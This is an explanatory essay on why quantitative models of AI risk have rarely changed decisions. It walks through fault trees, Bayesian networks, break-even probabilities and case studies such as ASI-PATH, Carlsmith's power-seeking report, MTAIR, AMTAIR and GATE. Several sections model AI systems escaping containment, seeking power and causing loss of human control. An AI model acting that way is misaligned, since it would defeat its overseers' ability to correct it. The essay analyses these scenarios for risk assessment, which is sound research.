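# Why Formal Quantitative Models of AI Risk Have Rarely Changed Decisions

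## What is a formal model of AI risk, and when does it change a decision?

A formal quantitative model of AI risk is an explicit structure of variables and numbers that an analyst uses to calculate how likely a harm from artificial intelligence is, how large it might be, or what an action against it is worth. The harms are mostly severe. For example, an AI system might help criminals break into a power grid, help terrorists build a biological weapon, or escape the control of the people running it. Since 2016 researchers have borrowed tools for modelling these risks from nuclear engineering, decision analysis and climate economics. They hope their work will reach companies that develop advanced AI, foundations that fund safety research, and governments.

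Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit all call for assessments of severe risk but largely leave the method open. They also find no consensus on which method is best. Companies rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that ability is only the source of a risk. A threshold based on ability alone leaves out how often anyone would attempt an attack, how the victim would defend itself and how much damage would follow. A risk model includes these factors. Whether the model changes a decision also depends on how close the decision was without it.

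### Four models of one attack

Suppose a criminal group tries once a year to black out a region by attacking its electricity company. The numbers in this example are made up.

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident into the combinations of events that could cause it, joined by AND and OR. The analyst picks one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works backwards through its immediate causes. Here the top event is the blackout. To cause it, the group must get into the company's network AND run malicious code there. It gets in if it tricks an employee into giving up a password OR exploits a flaw in the software. Give the trick a 20% chance, the flaw 10% and the code 50%. For the OR, multiply the chances that each route fails and subtract the result from 1. For the AND, multiply the chances of success:

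P(entry) = 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28

P(blackout) = 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14

A model can map the possible causes of a failure without assigning them probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stressed in its *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) that a fault tree is a qualitative model, though analysts can and often do evaluate it with numbers. It added that a tree covers only the causes its analyst finds most credible. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) left probabilities out of their ASI-PATH model.

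Multiplying probabilities across an AND is correct only if the 50% is the chance of running the code *given that the group got in*. A group skilled enough to get in is probably also better than average at running the code, because both steps depend on skill.

A Bayesian network handles this more naturally. It is a graph of uncertain variables in which each has a probability table conditional on the variables that influence it. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of a security system whose two sensors share a power supply, and which a fire or an earthquake could knock out whole. Analysts have to augment an ordinary fault tree to represent such common causes, whereas in a network they draw an arrow. In the blackout example the common cause might be whether the group has an AI system that is good at hacking. Put the chance of that at 50%:

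| Does the group have the AI system? | Tricks an employee | Exploits a flaw | Runs the code once inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | 30% | 15% | 80% |
| No (50%) | 10% | 5% | 20% |

The columns average 20%, 10% and 50%, the same figures as in the fault tree. But a group with the AI system now succeeds 32.4% of the time and a group without it 2.9%, which averages to about 17.7%, compared with 14% in the fault tree. The field calls the gap between the rows uplift, meaning how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools available without it. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If a blackout has happened, the probability that the group had the AI system rises from 50% to about 92%.

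According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they consider rarely justified. The assumption is tempting because the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Murray and colleagues compromise by placing small fault trees inside a larger Bayesian network.

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for the decision-maker's choices and the value of outcomes. In the example, the AI developer could choose to check customers' identities before unlocking hacking-related features. The checks would cost $5 million and cut the chance that the group has the system from 50% to 10%. A blackout does $100 million of damage. With the checks, the probability of a blackout is 0.1 × 0.324 + 0.9 × 0.029, or about 5.9%. Expected damage falls from roughly $17.7 million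 to $5.9 million, so the checks save $11.8 million in expected damage, more than their $5 million cost.

The checks are worth their cost overall, but the developer bears that cost while the electricity company and its customers get most of the benefit. If the value node includes only the developer's profits, skipping the checks may well be the better option in the same diagram with the same probabilities. Shachter makes a related point about medical screening, where a patient's treatment is a decision in the patient's diagram but an uncertainty in the diagram of whoever offers the test. A model of AI risk built from society's point of view can therefore be correct and still give a company no reason to act.

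An integrated assessment model (IAM) joins a technical or physical system to an economy to compare policies or paths. An IAM calculates part of the cost of the checks, which was entirely an input in the influence diagram. Suppose the checks slow down the use of AI by honest businesses, and this reduces the output of a region that produces $10 billion a year by 0.05%. That adds $5 million to the cost, for a total of $10 million, and the checks are still worth it. If the slowdown reduces output by 0.1%, the total is $15 million and they are not. An IAM usually covers many years, so this year's output funds next year's AI, and a region that becomes richer and relies more on AI has more to lose from an attack. A Bayesian network cannot contain a loop like that directly, though an analyst can unroll it into a sequence of dates. The disadvantage of an IAM is that its answer also depends on assumptions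 about growth and investment that have little to do with hackers.

### Where the numbers come from

None of these structures supplies its own probabilities. Where records are thin, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities or quantities from specialists. In the version that Murray and colleagues adopt, experts first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the organisers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the threat in question, and few people do. The procedure is meant to restrain overconfidence, but it cannot make up for missing facts. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk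 Analysis*, warns that some experts may be unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and that others may shade their answers towards the decision they favour. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate on, as is normally the case for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Monte Carlo simulation carries that uncertainty through to the result. The analyst replaces each single figure with a range, draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. In the fault tree above, a draw of 12%, 6% and 35% gives a blackout probability of 6%, while a draw of 30%, 15% and 60% gives 24%. The collected results show how much the answer could vary given the experts' uncertainty, but not whether the experts' ranges were any good. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos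 and colleagues, 2025) lists this as the method's main weakness, along with the computing it needs. And if the analyst draws every input independently, the model again leaves out the common cause.

### The break-even probability

Much of this output is unnecessary for a yes-or-no decision about a precaution. The decision depends on whether the probability of harm is above or below the break-even probability, the level at which taking the precaution and skipping it have equal expected value.

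Call the probability of harm p and the loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk. Without it, the expected loss is pL. With it, the decision-maker pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The precaution pays when

C + (1 − r)pL < pL

which simplifies to C < rpL, and so to

p > C / (rL)

The identity checks cost $5 million and remove about two-thirds of the risk of a $100 million loss, so they are worth buying if the probability of that loss is above 7.5%. The fault tree's estimate of 14% and the network's 17.7% are both above that, so the more careful model gave a better estimate but didn't change the decision. If the checks had cost $11 million, the break-even probability would have been about 16.5%. That is between the two estimates, so using the network would have changed the decision from skipping the checks to buying them.

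At the scale of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers, the line can be very low. Take a precaution that costs $10 billion and halves the risk of a $10 trillion loss. Then C/(rL) is $10 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 0.2%. Now suppose a new model moves the estimated probability from 3% to 10%. The expected saving rises from $150 billion to $500 billion, which is an enormous revision, and it changes nothing, because the precaution was already worth buying fifteen times over. A move from 0.1% to 0.3% looks trivial beside it. Yet that move takes the expected saving from $5 billion to $15 billion and reverses the choice. (Shachter puts the general rule in terms of a weather forecast: if someone would choose the same holiday whatever the forecast, seeing it has no value.)

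Whether the probability is 3% or 10% can still affect a decision. With the same r and L, a precaution costing $250 billion breaks even at 5%, so it is worth taking at 10% but not at 3%. The share r can matter just as much. If the $10 billion precaution removed only 2% of the risk instead of half, its break-even probability would also be 5%. People who agree that the danger is serious may therefore still need a model to estimate how well a given safeguard works.

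The formula also assumes that the decision-maker cares about average losses. Paté-Cornell points out that expected loss is an insufficient guide for someone who is risk-averse and gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. Such a person would usually buy the precaution at a lower probability than the formula gives. Some losses also have no price. When US agencies cannot fully quantify what a rule would achieve, the White House budget office recommends that they report break-even figures.

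### A scale of influence

Changing a decision is the strongest effect a model can have. The scale below separates it from several weaker effects that people easily mistake for it.

| Rung | What has happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A decision-maker or an official adviser refers to the model | The reference itself, in a policy paper, company framework or speech |
| Requirement | A law, regulation or binding company policy obliges someone to build or consult such a model | The text of the rule, detailed enough to tell a quantitative model from a general risk assessment |
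| Record | The model's output appears in the papers on which a particular decision rests | A memo, impact analysis or board paper that contains the figure and predates the decision |
| Difference | The decision would have gone another way without the model | A draft or default that changed once the figure arrived, testimony from those who decided, or a comparable decision that people made without a model |

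Models need not climb these rungs in order. For example, a company can act on a private spreadsheet that nobody cites, and a rule can require a firm to produce a model that nobody reads. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model severe risks by "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. The Code therefore requires some modelling without giving any particular model standing.

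A quantitative analysis can also be on file without making a difference to the decision. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the US Department of Transportation had a cost-benefit analysis for a rule on rear visibility in cars, but justified going ahead largely by citing things its figures did not capture. These included the fact that many victims were very young and the lifelong anguish of parents who had run over their own children.

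Difference is the hardest rung to establish, because nobody can observe the same decision made without the model. The break-even probability offers a partial check. If every serious existing estimate was on the same side of it as the model's estimate, the model is very unlikely to have changed a choice based on expected cost. It might still have mattered by giving an official political cover or revealing a safeguard that nobody had considered. A model's result can also turn decision-makers against modeling. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early calculation that put the probability of mission success unacceptably low. The result discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, the agency relied on qualitative methods.

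Private use is hard to observe because companies rarely publish board papers. A detailed model of an attack could also help an attacker, and a written estimate that a product might kill people could be used against the company in court. Jackson and colleagues recommend "tiered disclosure", in which some of the material is not made public. Few outsiders could have known about the first uses of influence diagrams. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used them in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

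A US agency that has to publish an analysis of a major rule will normally leave a public record of any model it relied on, so the lack of a record is decent evidence that it did not rely on one. The lack of a record is much weaker evidence for an AI company or a private foundation, which has no duty to publish such an analysis.

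## What became of the Bayesian-network and influence-diagram models?

Private use of these models would be hard to see from outside, but the models are public, so anyone can check whether they were ready to inform a choice. A model has to estimate both how large the risk is and how much some action would reduce it, and most of these models never did both.

### ASI-PATH: a fault tree without probabilities

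Barrett and Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, circulated ASI-PATH in April 2016 and published it in a journal the following year. Its top event is a global catastrophe at the hands of an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree covers one route to that outcome. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware, it does so again and again, and it ends up with a lead large enough to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold:

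1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. Someone builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The catastrophe requires all six, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Barrett and Baum attached five interventions to the lower branches as decision nodes. Review boards for risky research could stop a seed AI project or require containment. Confinement, such as keeping the AI disconnected from the outside world, and policing by other AIs could keep it from escaping. Enhancing human abilities might let people keep up with an AI that improved slowly, and encouraging safety research could make attempts to give the AI safe goals more likely to succeed.

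The published tree has no probabilities, so each condition is either true or false, and the arrows from the interventions have no strengths. Barrett and Baum explained that many of the quantities were highly uncertain and would take significant research to estimate rigorously. There were also many quantities to estimate. For example, the arrow for encouraging safety research appears 30 times, because an attempt at safe goals might fail at 30 places in the tree, and its strength could be different at each.

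Barrett and Baum were also unsure about some of the tree's logic. It includes four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI before launch, such as making its goals stable or leaving it open to correction. They did not know whether one of the four would be enough or whether all four were necessary, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?". If each measure fails 30% of the time, independently of the others, and any one is enough, the developers fail only when all four do, which happens 0.8% of the time. If all four are necessary, the developers fail 76% of the time. Better estimates of how often each measure fails would do little to narrow that gap.

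Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, described how decision-makers could use a finished model to compare regulation backed by treaties, covert action by security agencies against dangerous projects, and funding for safety research. One obstacle was the value of preventing human extinction, for which published estimates ran from $600 trillion to infinity. If the loss is infinite, any effective precaution looks worth its cost, however unlikely the catastrophe, so the model can't help in choosing between precautions. To avoid this problem, Barrett and Baum suggested cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal and so doesn't need a dollar value for extinction. As an illustration, they compared a worldwide halt to superintelligence development with research on safety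 measures. They wrote that the research might be better value "depending on the details", but the tree was missing the numbers for those details.

They also suggested using value of information to decide which research on the risk deserved money, which would have required the same missing numbers.

The intended users were governments, oversight groups and anyone sponsoring or doing research towards superintelligence. Neither paper names one that had asked for the model or had a decision pending. Some people close to such decisions did see a draft. The acknowledgements thank Luke Muehlhauser and Daniel Dewey, who both worked on AI at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Miles Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI. Barrett and Baum argued that the most useful results of a risk analysis are often the insights and discussions along the way rather than the final figures. The draft may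 have been useful in this way, but an idea someone picks up while commenting rarely leaves a record.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith did publish numbers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he released in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. The report divides the question into six premises about AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people and resources. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

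| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
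| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers could not tell which of them he now thought more likely.

The calculation includes no actions or costs. It supplies p in the break-even formula but not r, the share of the risk that a precaution would remove. A foundation could use it to decide whether the problem deserved attention, but would need more information to choose between two grants.

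*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* replaced this kind of chain with a Bayesian network. The essay was addressed to the Future Fund, a foundation that was offering prizes for work on its AI forecasts. The author, a specialist in inference rather than AI, objected that a chain hides common causes. For instance, a strong incentive to have human-level AI makes people more likely both to build it and to use it. The network gave a 1.68% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100.

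The better structure does not by itself explain the lower figure for 2070, as the essay's teaching example shows. The example starts with a 30% chance that human-level AI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so, which gives a 24% chance that it is built. The author then adds incentives as a second cause, and the answer drops to about 17%. But the new probabilities imply only a 56% chance that someone builds a feasible system, and putting 56% into the original chain would also have given about 17%. Thinking about incentives may be a good reason to prefer 56% to 80%, but adding them to the model did not by itself lower the answer.

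### MTAIR: a map waiting for numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) had a wider scope. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, David Manheim (2021) described it as an attempt to map the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and turn the map into software for planning and decision support. The project built on a diagram of such disagreements that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year, and part of the team volunteered.

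The map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) starts with analogies and general beliefs about machine intelligence. It then covers the possible paths to high-level AI, how suddenly its abilities might grow, and whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own. The last parts cover what different kinds of safety research could achieve and how people might lose control of AI.

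The team drew all this in Analytica, a commercial program for influence diagrams in which a box can contain another diagram. An arrow means that learning about one variable should change the estimate of another, whether or not the first causes the second. Once the boxes contain probabilities, the program can run a Monte Carlo simulation.

In the second phase, experts were to supply those probabilities, and users could replace any they disagreed with. One planned use would have made the model a decision model, by comparing strategies for making AI safe and showing how the payoff of each would change if, say, computer hardware improved faster than expected.

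*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the project's series, explains why the team did not just send out a questionnaire. Researchers disagreed about what the central terms meant, so two people giving 30% might be answering different questions. People who were not already worried about a risk often could not answer questions about it usefully, and leaving them out would bias the results. The team therefore began with pile sorting, an exercise from anthropology in which participants sort cards with terms from the field into groups and explain their reasons. By the time of the post, team members had tried this among themselves but not with outside experts, and they had not worked out how to summarise the results. They hoped to inform decision-makers in the effective altruism movement, which directs a lot of money to AI safety, and said the map might prove more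 valuable than any numbers in it.

The 2022 report describes software that could accept probability estimates. In 2023 Aryeh Englander, one of the project's leaders, published *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* with Sammy Martin and Lonnie Chrisman, who works for the company that makes Analytica. They built a model of about 150 objects around Carlsmith's argument, which they adapted into seven steps. They used Carlsmith's own probabilities and those of the researchers who had reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy. This gave MTAIR a working model with expert probabilities, but the model was smaller than planned. It covered a much shorter argument than the map did, and the foundation had collected the estimates for a different purpose. The three wrote that Carlsmith's was the only detailed model they had so far.

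Anyone with a web browser could move sliders to enter their own probabilities, and choose which reviewers to believe and how much weight to give broader considerations such as the poor record of past futurists. The median reviewer's answers implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. A few reviewers had no result because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question. The essay "Dissolving AI Risk" argues that allowing for uncertainty in each step makes the danger look smaller. When the model was used to check this, the median fell, but the average, which an expected-cost decision depends on, hardly moved.

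The three named estimating the value of policies as one of the method's main benefits, but the only outputs they presented were probabilities of catastrophe.

Their discussion of structure has a consequence for policy that they did not calculate. In Carlsmith's version, disaster requires every step to happen, so a precaution that halves the chance of one step and leaves the others alone halves the whole risk. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks instead that many things all have to go right for us to survive. Suppose survival depends on solving six independent problems, each with a 70% chance of success. The chance of catastrophe is then about 88%, and solving one problem for certain only lowers it to 83%, which removes about 6% of the risk. With the same cost and the same possible loss, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the precaution is almost nine times as high in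 the second case. A funder deciding on a single project would therefore want to know which structure is right as well as how likely the disaster is.

Englander, Martin and Chrisman cited a success from another field to support their approach. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with the old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. By their account, a model shifted the argument to specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and California's legislature wrote it into law. If they are right, the model affected the decision. But the organisations there had a fixed set of platforms to deal with and a legislature that could settle the matter. MTAIR had no comparable list of options and no body waiting for its results.

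The publicly documented uses of MTAIR are modest and far removed from decisions about grants or regulation. One of the builders took the model to a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Participants proposed splitting the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems in two, and found that the $1 trillion of damage fitted badly with scenarios in which AI takes over quietly. A commenter on the article thought the model might settle a prediction market on whether the economist Tyler Cowen would accept that a mathematical model of AI existential risk existed.

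### AMTAIR: networks from a language model

Building such models by hand is slow. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to speed it up with AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Meyer wanted the system to help people compare rival views of AI risk and test policies against each.

In the thesis chapter *AMTAIR*, Meyer describes software that works in five stages. It cleans up a document, extracts the argument with a language model, checks the result, builds the network and displays it. The extraction takes two passes. In the first, the language model lists the variables and what influences what, as an indented outline that a person can correct. The software then writes a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model answers these in the second pass,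 using the document's own figures where there are any and otherwise translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The design uses the least informative assumption for any remaining gaps.

Meyer first tried the system on a textbook example with three variables: rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The published table gives a 32% chance that the grass is wet and a 45% chance that the sprinkler is on. These two figures are evidently swapped, because the conditional probabilities in the same table give about 32% for the sprinkler and 45% for the grass.

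Something similar happened in the main test, on Carlsmith's report. The system produced a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, which needed more than 100 probabilities. Carlsmith's chain has only six, so the language model had to infer many of the rest. An excerpt gives a 20.8% chance that humanity loses control, a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe, and no other way for a catastrophe to happen. These imply a risk of about 20%, but the excerpt puts it at 5%. The 20.8% is exactly the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his first three premises, that such systems are feasible, wanted and hard to make safe, and it appears to have been assigned to the wrong variable. His figure for loss of control was 5.4%. This kind of error could badly mislead a policymaker, and simple arithmetic can catch it.

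Meyer did not measure AMTAIR's error rate, but suggests that the system would be useful if it got perhaps 70–80% of an argument's structure right. The nearest thing to a benchmark is a comparison between two people, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who each extracted a network by hand from a paper on the risks of near-term AI. They agreed almost completely on the structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR takes under two minutes. The exercise shows how much room for interpretation the text leaves, but not how often the software is wrong.

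Meyer took AMTAIR further than MTAIR's 2023 model in one respect, by working through a specific policy in which a government requires developers to have an AI system certified as safe before deploying it. Meyer assumed, by analogy with unnamed regulations in other fields, that certification would be 80–90% effective, and lowered the chance of deploying a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%. The modeled risk of existential catastrophe then fell from about 5% to 1.2%.

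Almost all of that result comes from the assumption rather than from the other variables in the network. If one link in a chain falls from 70% to between 10% and 20%, the product falls in the same proportion, from 5% to between 0.7% and 1.4%. A government would need to find out whether certification works that well, and the example has no evidence on this. The example also leaves out the cost of certification, so a government could not use it to decide whether to require certification.

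In an appendix, *From Prototype to Platform*, Meyer imagines different screens for intended users including a Pentagon strategist, a safety researcher and a congressional staffer. Meyer is more cautious in the *Discussion* chapter, recommending the system for research under expert supervision and warning against unvalidated use in real-time decisions. Meyer also calls adversarial testing essential there, but reports no results, only a plan for the tests and some expected weaknesses. Meyer writes that researchers began working with the extracted outlines even without probabilities, but does not name the researchers.

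Another line of work starts from the decision. Jackson and colleagues describe a Bayesian network for judging whether a risk has crossed a threshold, which could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. Jackson had proposed the network in earlier work on AI-enabled cyberattacks, and it includes defences as well as threats. Neither Carlsmith's chain nor MTAIR tied its probability to an action in this way. The network's probability tables are again hard to fill, because they grow exponentially with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

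## What became of the integrated assessment models of AI?

Much of the cost of a safety rule such as Meyer's certification scheme could be lost economic growth. In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, released an integrated assessment model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). The paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's equations and default values.

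### How GATE works

GATE models a feedback loop. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more of the tasks that people are now paid to do. This raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

The first step turns dollars into "effective compute", the number of calculations that the world's AI chips can do in a year, adjusted for the quality of the software:

C = Q × S

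dQ/dt = H × I − 0.3 × Q

C is effective compute, Q is the stock of hardware in calculations per year, and S is how much more the software gets out of each calculation than it did at the start of 2025. H is the computing power that a dollar of new chips buys, and I is yearly spending on chips. The 0.3 is the share of the stock lost each year to failure and obsolescence. Expanding the stock quickly costs extra, because a chip factory takes about two years to build, and I leaves out this surcharge. Better software improves every chip at once, while better hardware only improves new chips. Research drives both. For software:

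growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is yearly research spending and θ is a constant fitted to recent progress. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. With φ at 0.32, each doubling of S slows further progress by about 20%. The hardware equation has the same form, and both kinds of progress slow as they approach an assumed limit.

The second step turns compute into automation:

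f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(X/X₀) / log(X₁/X₀)

Here f is the share of all work tasks that AI can do, and f₀ is its starting value, set at 10%. X is the compute that went into training the largest model, scaled up because a model can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. Automation starts to rise at X₀ and is complete at X₁. The default X₁, 10^36.5 calculations, comes from a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used about 5 × 10^25. Between X₀ and X₁, each tenfold increase in X automates roughly another 15% of tasks.

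Compute that isn't used for training runs "digital workers". The number on a given task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Output then follows from

Y = A × K^0.35 × W^0.65

W = [average over all tasks of (L + N)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is world output, A is a fixed level of productivity, and K is capital other than computers. W is total labour, and L and N are the numbers of human and digital workers on each task, with N at zero where AI can't yet do the task. The default for ρ is −0.65. A negative value means plenty of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI could do unlimited amounts of a third of all tasks. With these defaults and the same capital, output would rise by only half if the displaced workers dropped out of the labour force, and would nearly double if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

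In the last step an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital. The planner's aim is to maximise

∑ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

summed over all years t. Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth, β is the rate at which the future counts for less (5% a year), and η, set at 1.45, governs how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

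### A quarter of the world's output

Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. The investment figure is more than a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that the model's builders estimated the major AI firms had invested in 2024. The growth projection can't be checked yet, but Potlogea and Ho thought it extremely unlikely. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* still described the economic effects of AI as muted.

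The planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and getting AI that could do all their work even slightly sooner would be worth huge sums. Unlike real investors, the planner also knows in advance that full automation is possible and how much compute it takes. A real company that makes a breakthrough also has to share much of the benefit with its competitors and customers. Epoch wrote optional add-ons to account for investors' uncertainty and for shared benefits. The one for shared benefits barely changed investment in 2025. Adding a 50% chance that AI never gets past 30% of tasks brought investment down to about 15% of world output, still far above anything observed. A third add-on stops workers from changing tasks. With all three switched on, growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho offered several explanations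 for the gap between the model and actual investment, including expected regulation and the cost of robots, but could not say which mattered most.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model and put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. They liked some of the engineering. Benzell had not seen other economists think hard about the difference between compute for training a model and compute for running it. They least trusted the step from compute to automation, because nobody knows the shape of that curve. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, the boom moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. He thought a planning tool should allow for a future in which growth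 doesn't take off.

They also objected to ρ, the single number that describes how well any kind of work can replace any other. It makes trimming a hedge and driving a bus as interchangeable as any other pair of tasks. It also stays the same however capable AI becomes, even though an AI that begins by assisting skilled workers may end up replacing them.

Epoch AI's main defence was that it never meant GATE to forecast. Its *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, called the enormous initial investment unrealistic and advised against reading the results as precise predictions. Epoch's documentation describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions. Potlogea and Ho added that the criticism came from both sides, since some AI researchers thought the model far too cautious. For example, GATE has no growth in technology outside AI and does not allow software to improve itself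 rapidly while the economy grows at a normal pace. Potlogea and Ho concluded that economists who are confident that AI won't cause a growth explosion should be less confident.

That conclusion is stronger than the model can support. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the answer in the middle is about right, because both sides may have found real faults. The default projection for investment in 2025, the only one that anyone could check at once, was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. The model's builders couldn't identify the reasons, and the same investment drives the model's growth. GATE does show that a standard growth model can produce very fast growth well before AI can do everything. A finance ministry could use that as a scenario, but would have little reason to put the numbers in a budget.

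### What GATE can say about safety

GATE does not model catastrophe or any other harm from AI. The planner's welfare depends only on consumption, and no equation represents AI killing people, destroying capital or escaping control. The closest thing to a damage term is a limit on computing set by the heat that chips give off. Climate models of the same type, by contrast, reduce output by the damage that warming does.

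This limits the model's use in safety policy more than the doubtful growth figures do. Users can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation, but in the standard version the planner has already found the best path available, so a cap cannot raise welfare under any choice of parameters. The add-on for shared benefits tilts the model further against regulation, because it covers only the good that research does for others. Developers also don't bear all the harm from a misused or uncontrollable system, and a model that included this might find that they invest too much. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged in a parenthesis that the case for more investment has to be weighed against the harms.

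GATE could supply C in the break-even formula, the cost of a precaution, but the estimate would depend heavily on its growth assumptions. With the default settings, AI soon makes the world economy grow by 23% a year, so any delay is extremely expensive. If the true figure is closer to 5%, the model greatly overstates the cost of a cautious policy.

### Jones on growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put extinction into the calculation and left out almost everything else. In the first model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones treats all of this as happening at once, with survivors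 consuming c forever after. If u(c) is the value of a year of life at that level of consumption, and death counts as zero, society should choose T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer adds g × c × u′(c) to the value of survival, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also loses δ × u(c) through the added risk. Society should stop when the two are equal, and dividing both by c × u′(c) gives

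δ × v(c) = g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and Jones puts consumption at about $40,000 per person per year, so v is about 6 today. An AI that would bring 10% growth is therefore worth switching on only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

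How long society should leave the AI on depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. The timing depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls and plays the same role as η in GATE. If γ is 2, then v(c) = 7c − 1, with today's consumption set at 1, and v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of 57%. That takes 4.5 years at 10% growth, and the total risk of extinction is about 4%. If γ is 1, then v(c) = 6 + log c, and consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, during which society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, society should never start under either value of γ.

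Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1% and the 2%. A second model avoids the problem by calculating the largest one-time risk that would be acceptable. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
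| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

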